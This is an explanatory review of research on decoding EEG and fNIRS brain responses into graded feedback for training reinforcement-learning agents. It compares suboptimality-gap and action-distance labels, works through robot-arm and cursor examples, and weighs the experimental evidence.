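# Using brain and body signals to measure how far an action is from optimal

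## The basic idea and the terms it uses

Researchers who train artificial agents sometimes use a person's brain or body signals as feedback. A device records these signals while the agent acts, and a statistical model uses the recording to evaluate what the agent did. In most of this work, the model predicts only whether the person perceived an error. In a smaller and more recent line of work, it estimates numerically how far each action fell short of the best one available.

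*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Tufts University in which participants sat two feet from a screen on which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and carry it to a marked spot. Each participant wore a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead into the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which earlier studies connect with decisions about reward. The arm began each attempt competently. In some attempts, the software then made it fail, either by moving it smoothly to the wrong place or by adding random noise to its joints, so that it jerked about, dropped the cube or threw it. The headband recorded changes in blood flow throughout, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could work out from those recordings how badly the arm was performing.

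### From an action to a training signal

At every time step, the simulation logs the arm's situation, the move it made and any reward it earned, so the researchers know exactly what the participant was shown. The participant sees the action and, if they are paying attention, notices that something is wrong. Noticing this changes the brain's electrical activity within a fraction of a second and its blood oxygenation over several seconds. The device records one of these changes as a signal.

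The decoder is a model that turns a stretch of recorded signal into a class or a number. To train it, researchers need a ground-truth label for each stretch, which is a suboptimality value they compute from the task itself. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Tufts study, computed this label using ten near-optimal policies, which are trained agents that perform a task almost as well as possible. It compared the arm's action with the action each policy would have chosen in the same position, and averaged the differences. Once trained, the decoder needs only the signal. Its continuous output, called the neural score, estimates how suboptimal the action was.

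Researchers can then use the score to train the agent. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) did this for the cube task with stored recordings, in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used the decoder's output to adjust the agent's reward, its estimate of an action's value, or the priority it gave to learning again from a past experience.

The label for each action comes from the task, not from asking the participant how bad the action looked. The decoder can therefore succeed only to the extent that the participant's reaction follows the task's standard. Santaniello and colleagues assume that the participant's judgment agrees with a near-optimal policy, and they list this assumption among their limitations.

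### What a mistake costs

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (here, the positions of the arm, the cube and the goal) and takes an action, such as moving left or closing the gripper. It then receives a reward, which is a number. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the attempt, though many algorithms use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) point out in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* that this search uses only evaluative feedback, without labeled examples of correct behavior.

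Measuring how bad an action was requires two further quantities. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. Q\*(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The suboptimality gap, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), is the expected return the agent loses by taking action a instead of the best action in state s. It is zero for the best action and never negative.

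Suppose the arm is holding the cube near the edge of the table, three moves from the goal. Each move loses 1 point and delivering the cube earns 10. The most the arm can score from here is 10 − 3 = 7, so V\* is 7. If it moves one step the wrong way, it will need four more moves, five in total, so the most it can score is 10 − 5 = 5. If it opens its gripper, the cube falls to the floor and the attempt ends with a score of −1.

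| Action | Q\*(s,a) | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube toward the goal | 7 | 0 |
| Swing one step away from the goal | 5 | 2 |
| Open the gripper over the edge | −1 | 8 |

"Far from optimal" could also refer to action distance, which is how much the chosen action differs from the actions of near-optimal policies, regardless of how much the difference affects the result. A small movement can do more harm than a large one. Opening the gripper is a tiny movement that ruins the attempt, while the swing might look dramatic but loses two points. The continuous label in the Tufts work is an action distance, so a decoder that predicts it well does not necessarily predict the gap.

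### Feedback without a button

All of this requires a reward, and a good reward is hard to specify. An agent that earns points only for finishing the task has almost nothing to learn from while it is still failing. A more detailed reward takes expert tuning and tends to fit only one task, as Kim (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis from Korea University. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's evaluations instead. A person presses a button to approve or disapprove, annotates a stretch of behavior, or picks the better of two attempts, and training adjusts the policy toward what the person favored. The method now plays a large role in training and fine-tuning state-of-the-art AI systems.

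Giving feedback by hand or voice also takes effort. Pressing buttons and comparing attempts require sustained attention and interrupt whatever the person was doing with the robot, which Kim sees as a particular obstacle when feedback has to be frequent and in real time. Tired evaluators may give shallow answers. These methods also exclude people with motor or speech impairments, the central problem in Santaniello and colleagues' 2026 paper. Some researchers have tried reading facial expressions and gestures instead, which removes the need for a button but still requires people to move freely. In some of those experiments, participants had to adjust their expressions on purpose.

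A brain response needs none of that, and it can also reflect preferences that nobody thought to put in the reward. In Kim's example, an arm reaches past household objects, and people usually want it to keep some clearance even when the path is longer. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues likewise see an advantage in the fact that the brain's error response can occur where correct behavior is relative and a reward function is hard to define.

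The claim that such feedback is nearly effortless has only limited support. In the 2025 Tufts experiment, participants rated watching the agent as less demanding than steering it in nearly every category of a standard workload questionnaire. But this is little evidence about whether watching is easier than pressing a button now and then. Participants also called two of the watching tasks, both simple video games, "boring". Boredom matters because an inattentive person has less of a reaction to decode.

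This kind of system is called a passive brain-computer interface, which monitors brain activity that the user is not trying to control. In an active interface, the user deliberately changes their brain activity to control a device, for instance by imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, warn against concluding that the user of a passive interface is inactive, since error responses tend to be smaller in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it.

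This literature also uses "passive" to describe tasks. In a passive task the person only watches the agent, while in an active task the person controls it. The Tufts participants who steered the arm with a game controller were doing an active task, but the brain-computer interface was still passive because they steered by hand and the headband only recorded.

### Electrical signals and blood signals

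Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference point. Any single cell contributes very little to the signal. According to *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026), a response visible at the scalp involves millions of synapses acting together. EEG equipment can take more than a thousand readings a second, so it can time a response to the millisecond. It is much less precise in locating where in the brain the response came from, and movement easily contaminates the signal.

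The most important EEG response here is the error-related potential (ErrP), which follows a perceived error. Researchers described it in the early 1990s in people who had to respond quickly to a stimulus and sometimes pressed the wrong key. The voltage over the front and center of the scalp dips roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds after the mistake. A positive wave called the error positivity (Pe) follows at about 200 to 500 milliseconds, and its size seems to be related to whether the person is aware of the error.

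People also produce the response when they see another person or a machine make a mistake, which is why recording someone who only watches a robot can be useful. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18 people watched another person make errors, and the dip came about 250 milliseconds after the wrong response. In studies where people watched robots, the pattern was a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400. The shapes and timings vary so much between experiments that the reviewers could not settle on one typical waveform for each kind of error.

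Textbook pictures of an ErrP show an average over many trials, which removes most of the noise. A system that gives feedback on individual actions has to detect the response in a single trial, which is harder. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles on this problem and found average detection accuracies from 54 to 87.2 percent. The lowest figure comes from a test with two participants, so it should not count for much. All 13 were laboratory studies, and in most the experimenters programmed the robot to err at random in 20 to 35 percent of trials.

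Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), the method behind the Tufts headband, uses light to track oxygen in the brain's blood. Near-infrared light passes fairly well through skin and bone, and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs it. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the light than hemoglobin without it at wavelengths above 800 nanometers, and less at wavelengths below. A device can therefore track both forms of hemoglobin by sending in light of two wavelengths and measuring how much returns. When a patch of cortex becomes active, the body supplies it with more oxygen than it uses, so oxygenated hemoglobin rises there and deoxygenated hemoglobin falls.

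*The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy for cognitive neuroscience* (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the blood response measured by fNIRS typically peaks about 5 seconds after the event and returns to its starting level after about 16. A faster device would not help much, because the blood itself responds slowly. fNIRS also reaches only the outer 1.5 to 2 centimeters of tissue. But it tolerates movement well and locates activity to within 2 or 3 centimeters, compared with 5 to 9 for EEG in the same paper.

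The difference in speed matters most for judging actions. A robot arm can make many small moves in 5 seconds. An ErrP can in principle single out one of them if the error has a clear onset. An fNIRS response blurs them together, which is why Santaniello and colleagues gave their decoder windows of roughly 5 to 7 seconds. A score from such a window reflects a stretch of behavior more than a single action.

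### Classes, numbers and what a number adds

A classification decoder sorts recordings into two or more categories, such as error and no error. The Tufts group also trained decoders with three categories, for optimal, suboptimal and worst-case behavior. A regression decoder outputs a number on a continuous scale.

The usual yardstick for regression is R², which compares the decoder's errors with those of someone who ignores the signal and always guesses the mean:

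R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

If four actions have true gaps of 0, 2, 2 and 8, their mean is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 36. If a decoder predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6, its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 6, and R² is 1 − 6/36, or about 0.83. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, guessing the mean every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative value. The result depends heavily on whose data the test uses. Santaniello and colleagues report an average of 0.77 for watched tasks with participants the decoder had trained on, but their regressors did not carry over to a held-out participant, meaning someone with no data in the training set.

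In the example of the arm at the edge of the table, even a flawless yes-or-no detector would give the same output for the harmless swing and the dropped cube, so training would discourage both equally. If the swing scored 2 and the drop scored 8, training could correct the drop four times as strongly, in proportion to the damage. But if noise in the recording raised the swing's score to 8, the agent would get a large push in the wrong direction. In the 2026 robot experiments, the continuous decoder did best in one setting and worst in another, so using a numerical score doesn't always improve training.

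A simpler way to get a continuous output is to use the classifier's probability. Kim does this, arguing that treating the ErrP as a yes-or-no event throws away information. If the decoder gives probability p that a stretch of EEG contains an error response, the agent receives a reward of 1 − p. This reward is graded, but it reflects the decoder's confidence that *some* error occurred, not how severe the error was. A participant may react unmistakably to the arm's swing in the wrong direction, which sends p close to 1, although the swing lost only two points. A subtle slip that loses the cube could leave p near one half. Confidence may well rise with severity on average, since people probably react more clearly to worse mistakes, but a classifier trained only on "error" and "no error" has no severity labels from which to learn the connection. A regressor does have such labels, though its score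 is only as meaningful as they are.

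## How to compute how far an action is from optimal

Researchers can compute ground-truth labels from the task as either suboptimality gaps or action distances. The suboptimality gap is closer to what people usually mean by a bad action, but action distance is easier to compute.

### The return an action loses

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the gap V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) the regret of an action. Its negative, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), is the optimal advantage. The gap's most useful property is that adding it up over every action in an attempt correctly measures how far the whole attempt was from optimal.

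Write gₜ for the gap at step t, γ for the discount factor, and V^π(s₀) for the return the agent can expect from its starting state s₀ under its own policy π. The performance difference lemma is then

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

where E is an average over the paths the agent itself takes. The left side is the agent's total loss against the optimal policy, and the right side is the discounted sum of its gaps. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002.

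*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof for the discounted case. Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) is the average of rₜ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁), the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state, so each gap is on average V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV\*(sₜ₊₁). When each gap is multiplied by γᵗ and the results are added up, the value of every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves V\*(s₀) minus the sum of the discounted rewards, and the average of that sum is V^π(s₀).

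The arm from the earlier example holds a cube three moves from the goal and can score at most 7. If it swings the wrong way, that action has a gap of 2 and leaves the goal four moves away, so the arm can now score at most 6. If it then drops the cube over the edge, that action scores −1 and has a gap of 6 − (−1) = 7. The drop would have had a gap of 8 before the swing, when the arm could still score 7. The whole attempt scores −2, which is 9 short of the original 7, and the two gaps also add up to 9. The gap is attractive for training because it adds up in this way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that replacing the reward with the exact optimal advantage leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

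The gap depends on what an action leads to on average, not on its actual outcome. Suppose the arm throws the cube at the goal, which loses 1 point like any other move. The cube lands there one time in ten, and otherwise the attempt ends. The throw is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so its gap is 7, even when it works. Knox and colleagues also define a version that uses the actual outcome, V\*(sₜ) − [rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁)]. By that measure, a successful throw has a gap of 7 − 9 = −2, which is better than optimal. The two versions agree when chance plays no part. When chance does play a part, a person who has just watched the cube land on the goal may well react to the actual outcome.

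V\* and Q\* can be difficult to compute. In a small grid world, a computer can find them almost exactly by working backward from the end of the task. For a robot arm with continuous positions, researchers have to estimate them with a trained model, so the gap is the difference between two estimates. If V\* is 7 and Q\* is 5 but each estimate may be off by 1, the computed gap could be anything from 0 to 4.

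### How different the action was

Action distance needs no value estimates. It needs only good policies whose choices researchers can look up in any state. In the label that Santaniello and colleagues use, aₜ is the agent's action, Eₖ(t) is its error against policy πₖ, and K = 10:

E(t) = (1/K) Σₖ Eₖ(t)

Their participants also saw two games with discrete actions: Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to pass between pipes. For these the error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

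Eₖ(t) = Σᵢ aₜ,ᵢ log(aₜ,ᵢ / πₖ(sₜ)ᵢ)

The robot arm has continuous actions (movement along three axes and a gripper command), so there the error is the ordinary straight-line distance:

Eₖ(t) = √ Σᵢ (πₖ(sₜ)ᵢ − aₜ,ᵢ)²

When aₜ is a single chosen action, the KL formula reduces to −log πₖ(a|s), because the vector aₜ has a 1 for that action and 0 for all the others, and every term with a 0 vanishes. The result is about 0.02 if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.98, about 0.69 at 0.5 and about 4.61 at 0.01. The label therefore measures how unlikely the near-optimal policies were to take the agent's action.

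For one kind of policy this is nearly the same thing as the gap. Some training methods reward a policy for its return and also for staying close to a reference policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the resulting optimal policy as

log(π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α

where α is the strength of the pull toward the reference policy, and Q and V take that pull into account. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, −log π\* is the gap divided by α plus a constant. With α = 1 and Q values of 7, 5 and −1 for the arm's three actions, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003. The KL labels are 0.13, 2.13 and 8.13, which are the gaps of 0, 2 and 8 with 0.13 added to each. A policy whose training considers only return need not behave like this. It may give the swing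 and the drop a probability of 0.01 each, and then both get 4.61.

The way the researchers caused failures also shaped the KL labels. In the two games, the software moved the best action's probability to the action the policy considered least likely. Flappy Bird has only two actions, so the failing agent always took the one its policy considered less likely. The label was therefore almost certain to jump whenever the failure mode switched on, and much of its variation may reflect that switch rather than finer differences between mistakes.

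The Euclidean error does not measure how many points an action loses. Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing an empty hall. All ten policies steer 0, but the robot steers 1, which adds a step to its route and loses 1 point. Later, at the top of a staircase, the policies again steer 0 and the robot again steers 1, but this time it falls and loses 100 points. The Euclidean error is 1 in both cases.

The distance from optimal is simpler to compute in EEG experiments with cursors. Researchers can measure the angle between the cursor's movement and the direct line to the target, or they can rotate the cursor's path by a set angle and use that angle as the label. They don't need a reference policy, because the best path across an empty screen is a straight line. However, the angle is not proportional to the wasted movement. One unit of movement at an angle θ from the direct line brings the cursor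 about cos θ units closer to a distant target, so it wastes about 1 − cos θ units. This is 0.06 at 20 degrees and 0.23 at 40 degrees, so doubling the angle nearly quadruples the waste.

### Two equally good routes

Santaniello and colleagues use ten policies because a task may have more than one optimal path, and a single reference policy would mislabel an agent that took a different optimal path. Averaging over the ten policies only partly solves this problem.

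Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and the routes to its left and right are equally good. Five policies steer −1 and five steer +1. An agent that steers −1 has an error of 0 against the first five and 2 against the others, for a mean of 1. An agent that steers 0, straight into the obstacle, has an error of 1 against all ten, so its mean is also 1. With discrete actions, the mean error can be higher for going straight than for taking a correct route. If each policy gives its own route a probability of 0.98 and each other action 0.01, and the error is the negative log probability, a correct route has a mean error of (0.02 + 4.61)/2, or about 2.31, and going straight has a mean error of 4.61.

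| Action | Gap | Mean Euclidean error | Smallest Euclidean error | Mean KL error | Smallest KL error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| Straight into it | cost of the crash | 1 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Right of the obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.02 |

An uneven split is worse. If seven policies steer −1 and three steer +1, an agent that steers +1 has a mean Euclidean error of 1.4, so a good route gets a worse label than a crash. The KL average still ranks the crash last, but it gives a correct action 0.02 where all ten policies agree and an equally correct action 2.31 at the obstacle. If a viewer sees nothing wrong in either case, the decoder has no signal from which to predict this difference.

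Taking the smallest error over the ten policies, instead of the mean, fixes all of these cases. But if one of the ten policies is bad, an agent that makes the same mistakes as that policy would then get a low error, whereas averaging dilutes the bad policy's influence. The effect on the Tufts labels depends on how often the ten policies disagreed. If they had all learned the same route, averaging would give no protection, and an agent on the other route would get the full error of 2.

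### When the reference policies are imperfect

To get near-optimal policies, researchers train agents on the task reward and then decide which of the resulting policies are good enough. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) score policies on a scale where random behavior is 0 and optimal behavior is 1, and count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. They can do this because the optimal return is known in their small grid world. For a robot arm, researchers have to judge by something like how often the policy completes the task.

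A policy can have a high average return and still choose badly in states it never reaches. By the performance difference lemma, its total loss includes gaps only from the states it visits. An arm with random noise in its joints ends up in states the policy never reaches, so the labels may be least reliable just after a failure, when researchers most want to know how far an action is from optimal.

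An imperfect reference also affects the two kinds of label differently. The lemma holds for any pair of policies, so if researchers replace V\* and Q\* with the values of an imperfect reference policy, the gaps still add up to the agent's loss against that reference. A gap can then be negative, which means the agent found a better action than the reference policy's. Because action distance can't be negative, a shortcut counts as an error if the reference policies all take a slower route.

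Knox and colleagues also use a set of policies to approximate V\*. In each state, they take roughly the highest value that any policy in the set would achieve there. The true maximum never exceeds V\*, and it gets closer to V\* as the set improves.

### Whether people judge actions this way

Experiments with buttons and sliders give some idea of whether people's reactions follow the gap.

Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which a van gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short path segments and chose the one they preferred. Earlier work had mostly assumed that people choose the segment with more reward in it, known as its partial return. The researchers tested this against a regret model, in which the probability of preferring segment 1 rises with the difference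 in summed gaps:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The partial return and regret models can rank the same two actions differently. For example, a car speeding toward a wall has lost nothing yet, while a car that scrapes the wall to escape a crash has lost a little. The first car scores higher under partial return, but the second scores higher under regret.

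On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model had a prediction loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over partial return is modest, since the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. Chance played no part in this game, so we can't tell from this result whether people were reacting to good decisions or to good outcomes.

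Under the regret model, a person has to recognize the best available action to see how far short the agent fell, which is difficult. *SP3O* (2026) objects to this requirement and proposes a model in which people need to understand only what happens under the policy they are evaluating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty when they taught participants to compute regret. The training moved participants' choices toward the regret model in the game they had trained on, but not in a new one, whereas the effect of training in partial return carried over to the new game. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to compute while learning a new game. Someone who watches a robot arm without this training may be judging it by a cruder quantity than regret.

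People's standards may also change with the agent. Algorithms that learn from approval and disapproval interpret that feedback differently. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) contrasts TAMER, which in effect treats a person's feedback as Q\*, with COACH, which treats it as the advantage over the agent's current policy, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is closer to the suboptimality gap, since it treats an approved action as being as good as the best one the agent has learned so far.

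The COACH interpretation scores an action relative to what the agent usually does. If the arm nearly always drops the cube over the edge, its expected return there is about −1, and a harmless swing worth 5 has an advantage of about +6. If the arm nearly always carries the cube to the goal, the same swing has an advantage of −2, although its gap from the optimal action is 2 in both cases.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that the same action can get positive or negative ratings depending on the behavior people saw before it. Participants watched a virtual dog that had to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and they rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Each participant saw the dog behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, and in the third round they all saw it take the same passable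 route. The first step of that route got an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the passable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

The ratings don't fit the advantage formula exactly, though. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, but people who had watched the passable dog do this gave it clearly negative ratings, as the gap would predict. Feedback seems to depend partly on the best available action and partly on what the person has come to expect. If brain responses work the same way, one fixed label per action will miss part of the signal, and the response to a given mistake may fade as the viewer gets used to a bad agent.

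People's expectations of what the agent will do next also matter. V\* and Q\* both assume that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead imagine what this particular agent is likely to do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is best for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. In their study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A viewer who has seen the robot arm drop three cubes may tense up as it carries the fourth along the edge of the table, even though the action has a gap of zero.

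Kim and colleagues use a similar idea when they define regret as V\*(s) − Q^μ(s,a), where μ is the policy the agent actually follows. Under this definition, the carry along the edge has higher regret if the agent is likely to slip later. Their method improved the training of language models on mathematics problems and preference data, but this is only indirect evidence about how people judge. The regrets of individual actions also no longer add up to the total loss, as they do in the performance difference lemma, because a later slip is counted both in its own regret and in the regret of the action before it.

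Finally, a person may want something that the task reward leaves out. In Kim's example of an arm that reaches past household objects, passing close to an object has a gap of zero if the reward covers only speed. Near-optimal policies also choose this action, so its action distance is small too. A viewer may react strongly to it, but because the label is low, training pushes the decoder to treat that reaction as noise. Labels based on viewers' own ratings would capture such preferences, but would require asking people for explicit feedback while collecting the training data.

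## Graded error responses in EEG

Whichever label researchers choose, a decoder can predict it only if the recorded response changes with the size of the error. If the brain responded the same way to every mistake, a decoder could detect errors but not estimate their size. EEG researchers have tested this mostly with cursor tasks, using the angle of the cursor's deviation to measure action distance.

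### From two classes to a continuous score

Most EEG decoders are trained to distinguish only two classes, error and no error. Many use linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies each feature of the recording (for instance, the voltage at one electrode at one moment) by a weight and adds up the results. LDA uses the weights that best separate the two classes relative to the noise. The output is w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. This output is a continuous number, which a threshold can convert to error or no error.

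The logistic function converts it into a posterior probability of error, the kind of output from which Kim computes a reward:

p(error|x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A two-class decoder can give a graded score if the brain's response is graded. Suppose a decoder uses only x, the voltage in microvolts 350 milliseconds after an event. This voltage averages 0 after correct moves and 4 after large errors, with a standard deviation of 2 across single trials in both classes. If the two classes are equally common, the LDA output is x − 2. A typical correct move then gets a 0.12 probability of being a large error, and a typical large error gets 0.88. A medium error that evokes 2 microvolts gets 0.5, even though the training data contained no medium errors.

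However, the probability flattens near the top regardless of how the brain responds. Going from 2 to 4 microvolts adds 0.38, but going from 4 to 6 adds only 0.10. The probability also depends on how common errors were in training. If 30 percent of the training trials contained errors and the decoder takes this into account, the 2-microvolt recording gets 0.30 instead of 0.50. A probability of 0.7 from one laboratory therefore may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

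### A decoder trained on the extremes

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) recorded EEG from 19 people as they watched a cursor jump around a 4 × 4 grid. Each jump took the cursor to a neighboring node, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and the target was one corner of the grid. The researchers labeled each jump with the angle between its direction and the direct line to the target. Participants pressed a key to say whether each jump was acceptable, but the system didn't use their answers.

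The cursor first made 600 random jumps per participant. The researchers used the EEG recorded during these jumps to train an LDA decoder for each participant. The decoder's inputs were the average voltages at 64 electrodes in eight consecutive windows between 50 and 450 milliseconds after the jump. The researchers trained it only on jumps straight toward the target (0°) and jumps at least 135° away from that direction.

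The decoder's average output rose linearly with jump angle across the angles between these two classes. On a scale from −1 to +1, the increase was 0.0035 per degree, or about 0.16 for every 45 degrees. The linear fit had an R² of 0.76, but it describes averages over many jumps, not single trials.

The grading appeared in the raw EEG as well as in the decoder's output. A peak about 180 milliseconds after the jump changed linearly with the angle (R² = 0.33), but it did not differ significantly among the three groups of jumps with the largest deviations, from 124° up.

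One possible reason is that these jumps were about equally bad. If the cursor is on the diagonal that leads to the target, a jump 45° off leaves the target as many jumps away as before, which wastes one jump. Jumps 90°, 135° and 180° off all leave it one jump farther away, so each wastes two. If every jump loses one point, the suboptimality gap stops growing at 90°. But participants may not have been counting jumps, and a limit on how strongly the brain can react would produce much the same pattern.

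Sixteen of the participants then went on to a closed loop, in which their brain responses steered the cursor. After each jump the decoder classified the response as "correct" or "incorrect", and a simple learning rule made the cursor more or less likely to go in that direction again. Zander and colleagues compared this cursor with one that moved at random and with a simulated one that received perfect feedback. The median number of jumps needed to reach the target was as follows:

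| Grid | Random | Guided by the decoder | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The decoder closed 82 percent of the gap between random and perfect performance on the small grid and 88 percent on the large one, although it had no training data from the large grid. The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor. Even with perfect feedback, the cursor took 10 jumps on the small grid, where the shortest route took two, because it still chose its directions partly by chance. Some runs were much slower than the medians. On the small grid, the 16 participants each watched 120 guided jumps, and the cursor hit the target 88 times in total, or about once every 22 jumps.

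The closed loop used only the yes-or-no classification, not the continuous output, so its success doesn't show whether a graded score would have worked better. Repeated yes-or-no answers can also add up to a graded signal. If the decoder accepts a direct jump 80 percent of the time and a slightly misdirected one 60 percent of the time, the cursor will gradually learn to favor the direct jump. An agent that rarely repeats the same action in the same situation has less opportunity to learn this way.

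### Errors near the limit of perception

Anyone can see a 45° error in a jump on a grid, but when errors are smaller, the size of the EEG response also depends on whether the person notices them.

In *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds* (Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2023), 16 people steered a cursor to a target with a joystick. In 30 percent of trials the cursor crossed an invisible boundary and began to move at an angle to the direction of the joystick, and the participant had to compensate. In the first two sessions this rotation was 20°, 40° or 60°. In the third session, about a month after the second, it ranged from 3° to 60° in steps of 3°. After each of these trials participants answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if they had noticed a rotation.

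The researchers trained a decoder on the first two sessions and applied it to the third. Its average posterior probability was 0.21 with no rotation and 0.86 at 60°. The probability rose roughly linearly up to about 30° and then flattened. Each participant contributed only about six trials per angle, so the shape of the average curve is more reliable than the shape of any one participant's curve.

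On average, participants started to answer "maybe" at about 8° and "yes" at about 12°. To compare these answers with the decoder, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's "yes" answers and another to the share of trials that the decoder classified as errors, and took the midpoint of each curve as a threshold. People with a higher threshold for answering "yes" also tended to have a higher decoder threshold, with a rank correlation of 0.60. The correlation is moderate and the sample is small, but the result suggests that the decoder's output reflects the error as each person perceives it. The same 10° rotation may therefore get different neural scores from two people if only one of them notices it.

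Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, used only small rotations, of 3°, 6°, 9° and 12°, with 32 participants in two groups of 16. They measured the error positivity (Pe) as the average voltage at the top of the head between about 340 and 520 milliseconds after the rotation began. It grew with the size of the rotation, with a rank correlation of 0.85 in one group and 0.69 in the other. In the first of these groups, the researchers also compared rotations that people reported with rotations that they missed:

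| Rotation | Average Pe when reported | Average Pe when missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.47 microvolts | 0.12 microvolts |
| 6° | 1.46 microvolts | 0.43 microvolts |

A 6° rotation that a person missed produced about the same Pe as a 3° rotation that they reported. We therefore can't infer the size of an error from the Pe unless we also know whether the person noticed it.

The response might therefore not be graded at all. Suppose the Pe were 2 microvolts whenever someone noticed an error and zero otherwise. If people noticed 40 percent of small errors and 80 percent of larger ones, the averages would be 0.8 and 1.6 microvolts. These averages would look graded even though each individual response was either zero or 2 microvolts. No decoder could then determine the size of a noticed error from one recording.

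The table is evidence against this explanation, because reported 6° rotations produced a Pe about three times as large as reported 3° rotations did. But guessing may account for some of the difference. Participants reported only 37 percent of the 3° rotations, and some of those reports were probably guesses, which would lower the average Pe for reported 3° rotations.

### How training changes the response

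Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people can learn to notice smaller errors. They trained two groups for five days, with 320 trials a day. After each trial, one group said whether there had been a rotation and then found out whether they were right. The other group saw the decoder's classification of their brain response next to the true answer, with a green circle when the two matched. The researchers asked this group to look for a mental state or strategy that would make the classification correct.

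| Share of rotations reported | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3°, decoder feedback | 31% | 53% |
| 3°, ordinary feedback | 50% | 37% |
| 6°, decoder feedback | 72% | 90% |
| 6°, ordinary feedback | 69% | 77% |

At 3° the two groups changed at significantly different rates, but the difference between them on the last day fell just short of significance. At 6° the groups differed significantly on the last day but not in their rates of change. The evidence that decoder feedback helps is suggestive at best. The group that received it started well behind at 3°, so some of its improvement may be catching up. Each daily figure is also based on only eight trials per person at each angle. Someone who became more willing to answer "yes" would report more rotations without seeing any better. The study had no sham feedback group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the brain signal from the effects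 of other differences in the feedback, such as its timing.

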